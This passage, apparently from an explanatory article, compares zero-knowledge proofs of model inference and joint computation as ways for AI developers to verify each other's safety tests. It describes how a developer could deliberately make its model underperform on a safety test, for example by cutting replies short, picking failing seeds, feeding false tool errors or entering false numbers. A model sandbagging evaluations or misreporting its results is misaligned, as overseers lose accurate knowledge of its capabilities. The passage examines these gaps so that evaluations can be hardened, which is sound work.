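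Help Net Security also gives FlashProve's speed as about 110 tokens per second. That rate matches a batch described by Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, in which 24 requests of 1,024 tokens each took 223 seconds. By default, each proof checks only the token that follows the 1,024, so the whole batch confirms 24 tokens. *Maverick* (2026), a paper on a different technique, cites 58.8 seconds for a single request. The group could require checks on more tokens, since the researchers found no measurable difference in speed when they checked every token of the reply, according to Ticong, in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*.

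Solberg's own system, Sable, always covers the whole reply. Solberg compares the largest systems as follows:

| System | Parameters (used per token) | What one run covers | Proving time on one GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 13 billion | 2,048 tokens | 803 seconds |
| FlashProve | 16 billion of 400 billion | 24 windows of 1,024 tokens | 223 seconds |
| Sable | 32.5 billion | 4,096 tokens | 92.5 seconds |
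| Sable | 32.5 billion | 16,384 tokens | 398 seconds |

The times aren't directly comparable because the GPUs and the statements proved differ. Sable is not zero-knowledge, and Solberg estimates that about 19,000 proofs would reveal the weights. It therefore suits models whose weights are already public. Auditors also need to be able to handle proofs of 106 to 477 MiB. A 4,096-token proof costs about 6.4 cents.

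### Using the proofs for a safety test

Researchers designed most of these systems for customers who fear that a provider will save money by substituting a cheaper model. A developer that wants its model to look harmless would cheat differently, so a safety test needs different guarantees:

- A hacking attempt can fail because of one wrong command. Song's system, FlashProve-Next, aims to prove runs of the model as companies actually serve it. At its default settings it tolerates violations of the sampling rule in just under half of the generated tokens. That deters a provider from switching to a cheap model, but it leaves plenty of room to spoil an attempt. Lowering the limit to a tenth would cost about 6.6 times as much, and a tenth of the tokens is still far too many.
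- Stopping a model early turns a success into a failure. According to Solberg, a reply cut short passes FlashProve's check as a shorter reply, while Sable also proves that the model stopped where its rules required.
- Repeated attempts need randomness. FlashProve does not check random sampling, and without it a model given the same input simply repeats the same attempt. Sable can prove that the model's random choices came from a seed that the developer didn't pick. Otherwise A could try many seeds and submit those that led to failure.
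- Proofs about a model don't cover what it reads. If A returns a false error message when the model's command has worked, the proof remains valid. Song explicitly excludes the truth of outside tools' outputs, so somebody else would have to run the practice networks.

The model covered by the proof may also differ slightly from the one in use. Companies normally run models with floating-point arithmetic, whose rounding can vary from run to run. FlashProve and Sable instead produce proofs for an integer version of the model. Ticong reports that none of 192 replies from an ordinary floating-point run matched the integer model's first choice at every position. A would therefore have to run the safety test on the integer version from the start. That version may be a little weaker. Solberg found that Sable's first choice agreed with the original model's at 86.3% of positions for one model. On two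 general benchmarks, the integer versions of two other models scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals.

Proving every token of a long test would take a lot of computation. Instead, A can commit to every reply and prove only those an auditor picks at random. If a weaker model wrote 5% of the replies, proving 59 would give about a 95% chance of catching at least one. At 58.8 seconds each, the proofs would take about an hour on one GPU.

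For now, checking evidence without revealing it works best for tests made of short questions, such as multiple-choice questions on virology. A test in which a model tries to break into a network can run to millions of tokens, while FlashProve's published measurements use 1,024-token windows. Sable ran out of GPU memory when Solberg tried a 32,000-token sequence.

The software could contain errors too. FlashProve's team proved the protocol's security in Lean, a language for machine-checked mathematics, but according to Help Net Security, the team doesn't guarantee that the paper, the Lean version and the running code all match.

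### Joint computation

The developers can also replace the trusted intermediary with secure multi-party computation, a calculation they carry out together. A, B and C want the product of their likelihood ratios without revealing the individual ratios. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so each developer takes the base-2 logarithm of its ratio, multiplies it by 100 and rounds the result. A's ratio of 3 becomes 158, B's ratio of 2 becomes 100, and C's ratio of 0.5 becomes −100.

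They agree to keep only the last three digits of every sum, so −100 counts as 900. Each developer splits its number into three random-looking pieces that add up to it, keeps one and sends one to each of the others:

| | Piece held by A | Piece held by B | Piece held by C | Sum (last three digits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's 158 | 412 | 905 | 841 | 158 |
| B's 100 | 277 | 630 | 193 | 100 |
| C's −100 | 518 | 766 | 616 | 900 |
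| Total | 207 | 301 | 650 | 158 |

Each developer adds up the pieces it holds and announces only that total. The three totals sum to 158, which corresponds to a combined ratio of about 3 and a joint estimate of 25%. No single developer can work out another's number from the pieces it received. But the result reveals as much as the intermediary's figure did, and if B and C pool their information, they can calculate A's ratio.

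The calculation is reliable only if the developers enter true numbers. If A enters 58 instead of 158, it claims a ratio of about 1.5, the joint estimate falls to 14.3%, and the release goes ahead. Sharing the test records prevented this kind of misreporting, but hiding the inputs allows it again. The group could prevent it by accepting only numbers signed by an auditor or by secure hardware. The group also can't see whether A's and B's tests overlap, so it may count the same evidence twice.

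Adding a few numbers this way takes only a few short messages. Developers and auditors could in principle run a model jointly without revealing the weights or test questions to each other, but this takes much more computation and communication.

### What all five methods leave open

| Method | What the group learns | What stays hidden from rivals | Main cost | False claims that survive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
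| Trusted intermediary | A combined finding | The records and models | Expert time, and the risk of a leak | "These are all our tests", if the developer withholds some |
| Hash commitment | That a record existed on a date and hasn't changed | The contents, until someone opens them | Almost nothing | Anything false that the record said from the start |
| Secure hardware | The score of an agreed test on a model with a given hash | The weights and the test questions | Special chips and trust in their maker | "The hardware was secure", if someone has tampered with it |
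| Zero-knowledge proof | That a committed model gave a certain output | The weights | Roughly 70 to 95 times the ordinary GPU time with FlashProve | "The test environment was fair" |
| Joint computation | A pooled figure | Each developer's input | Little for a few numbers, a lot for a whole model | Any false input |

None of the methods can show that a test was good. If A chooses a weak test that gives a likelihood ratio of 1.5, secure hardware will sign the result, a proof will confirm the model's answers, and the pooled estimate will still be too low. The group can reduce this problem by agreeing on the test beforehand. The program could also require a minimum effort, for example by doubling the token budget until the score stops rising. That would verify how much computing A used, but not whether better prompts or tools would have raised the score.

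Hashes and proofs can show that a particular model exists and gave certain answers, but they also can't show that A tested its most capable model. Ticong points out that customers need to get a model's commitment from a trusted party, not just from the company whose service they are checking, and the same is true for rivals. If A commits to an older version of its model, every later proof about that version will be correct, but none will cover the newer version.

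The most practical use of the proofs may therefore be to connect an evaluation to a model that outsiders can already see. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) describes proving which version is running as technically feasible and commercially useful, since an auditor could learn whether a company had changed a model after the evaluation. Anthropic also wrote in its post that such proofs "could contribute to a toolkit for verifying compliance with AI pacing requirements", according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Develops Tools to Confirm AI Models’ Identities* (2026). But an agreement to slow down would have to cover models that a company uses only internally. To find those, outsiders need to compare the company's computing bills and training records with its list of declared models, and for now that requires people inside the company.
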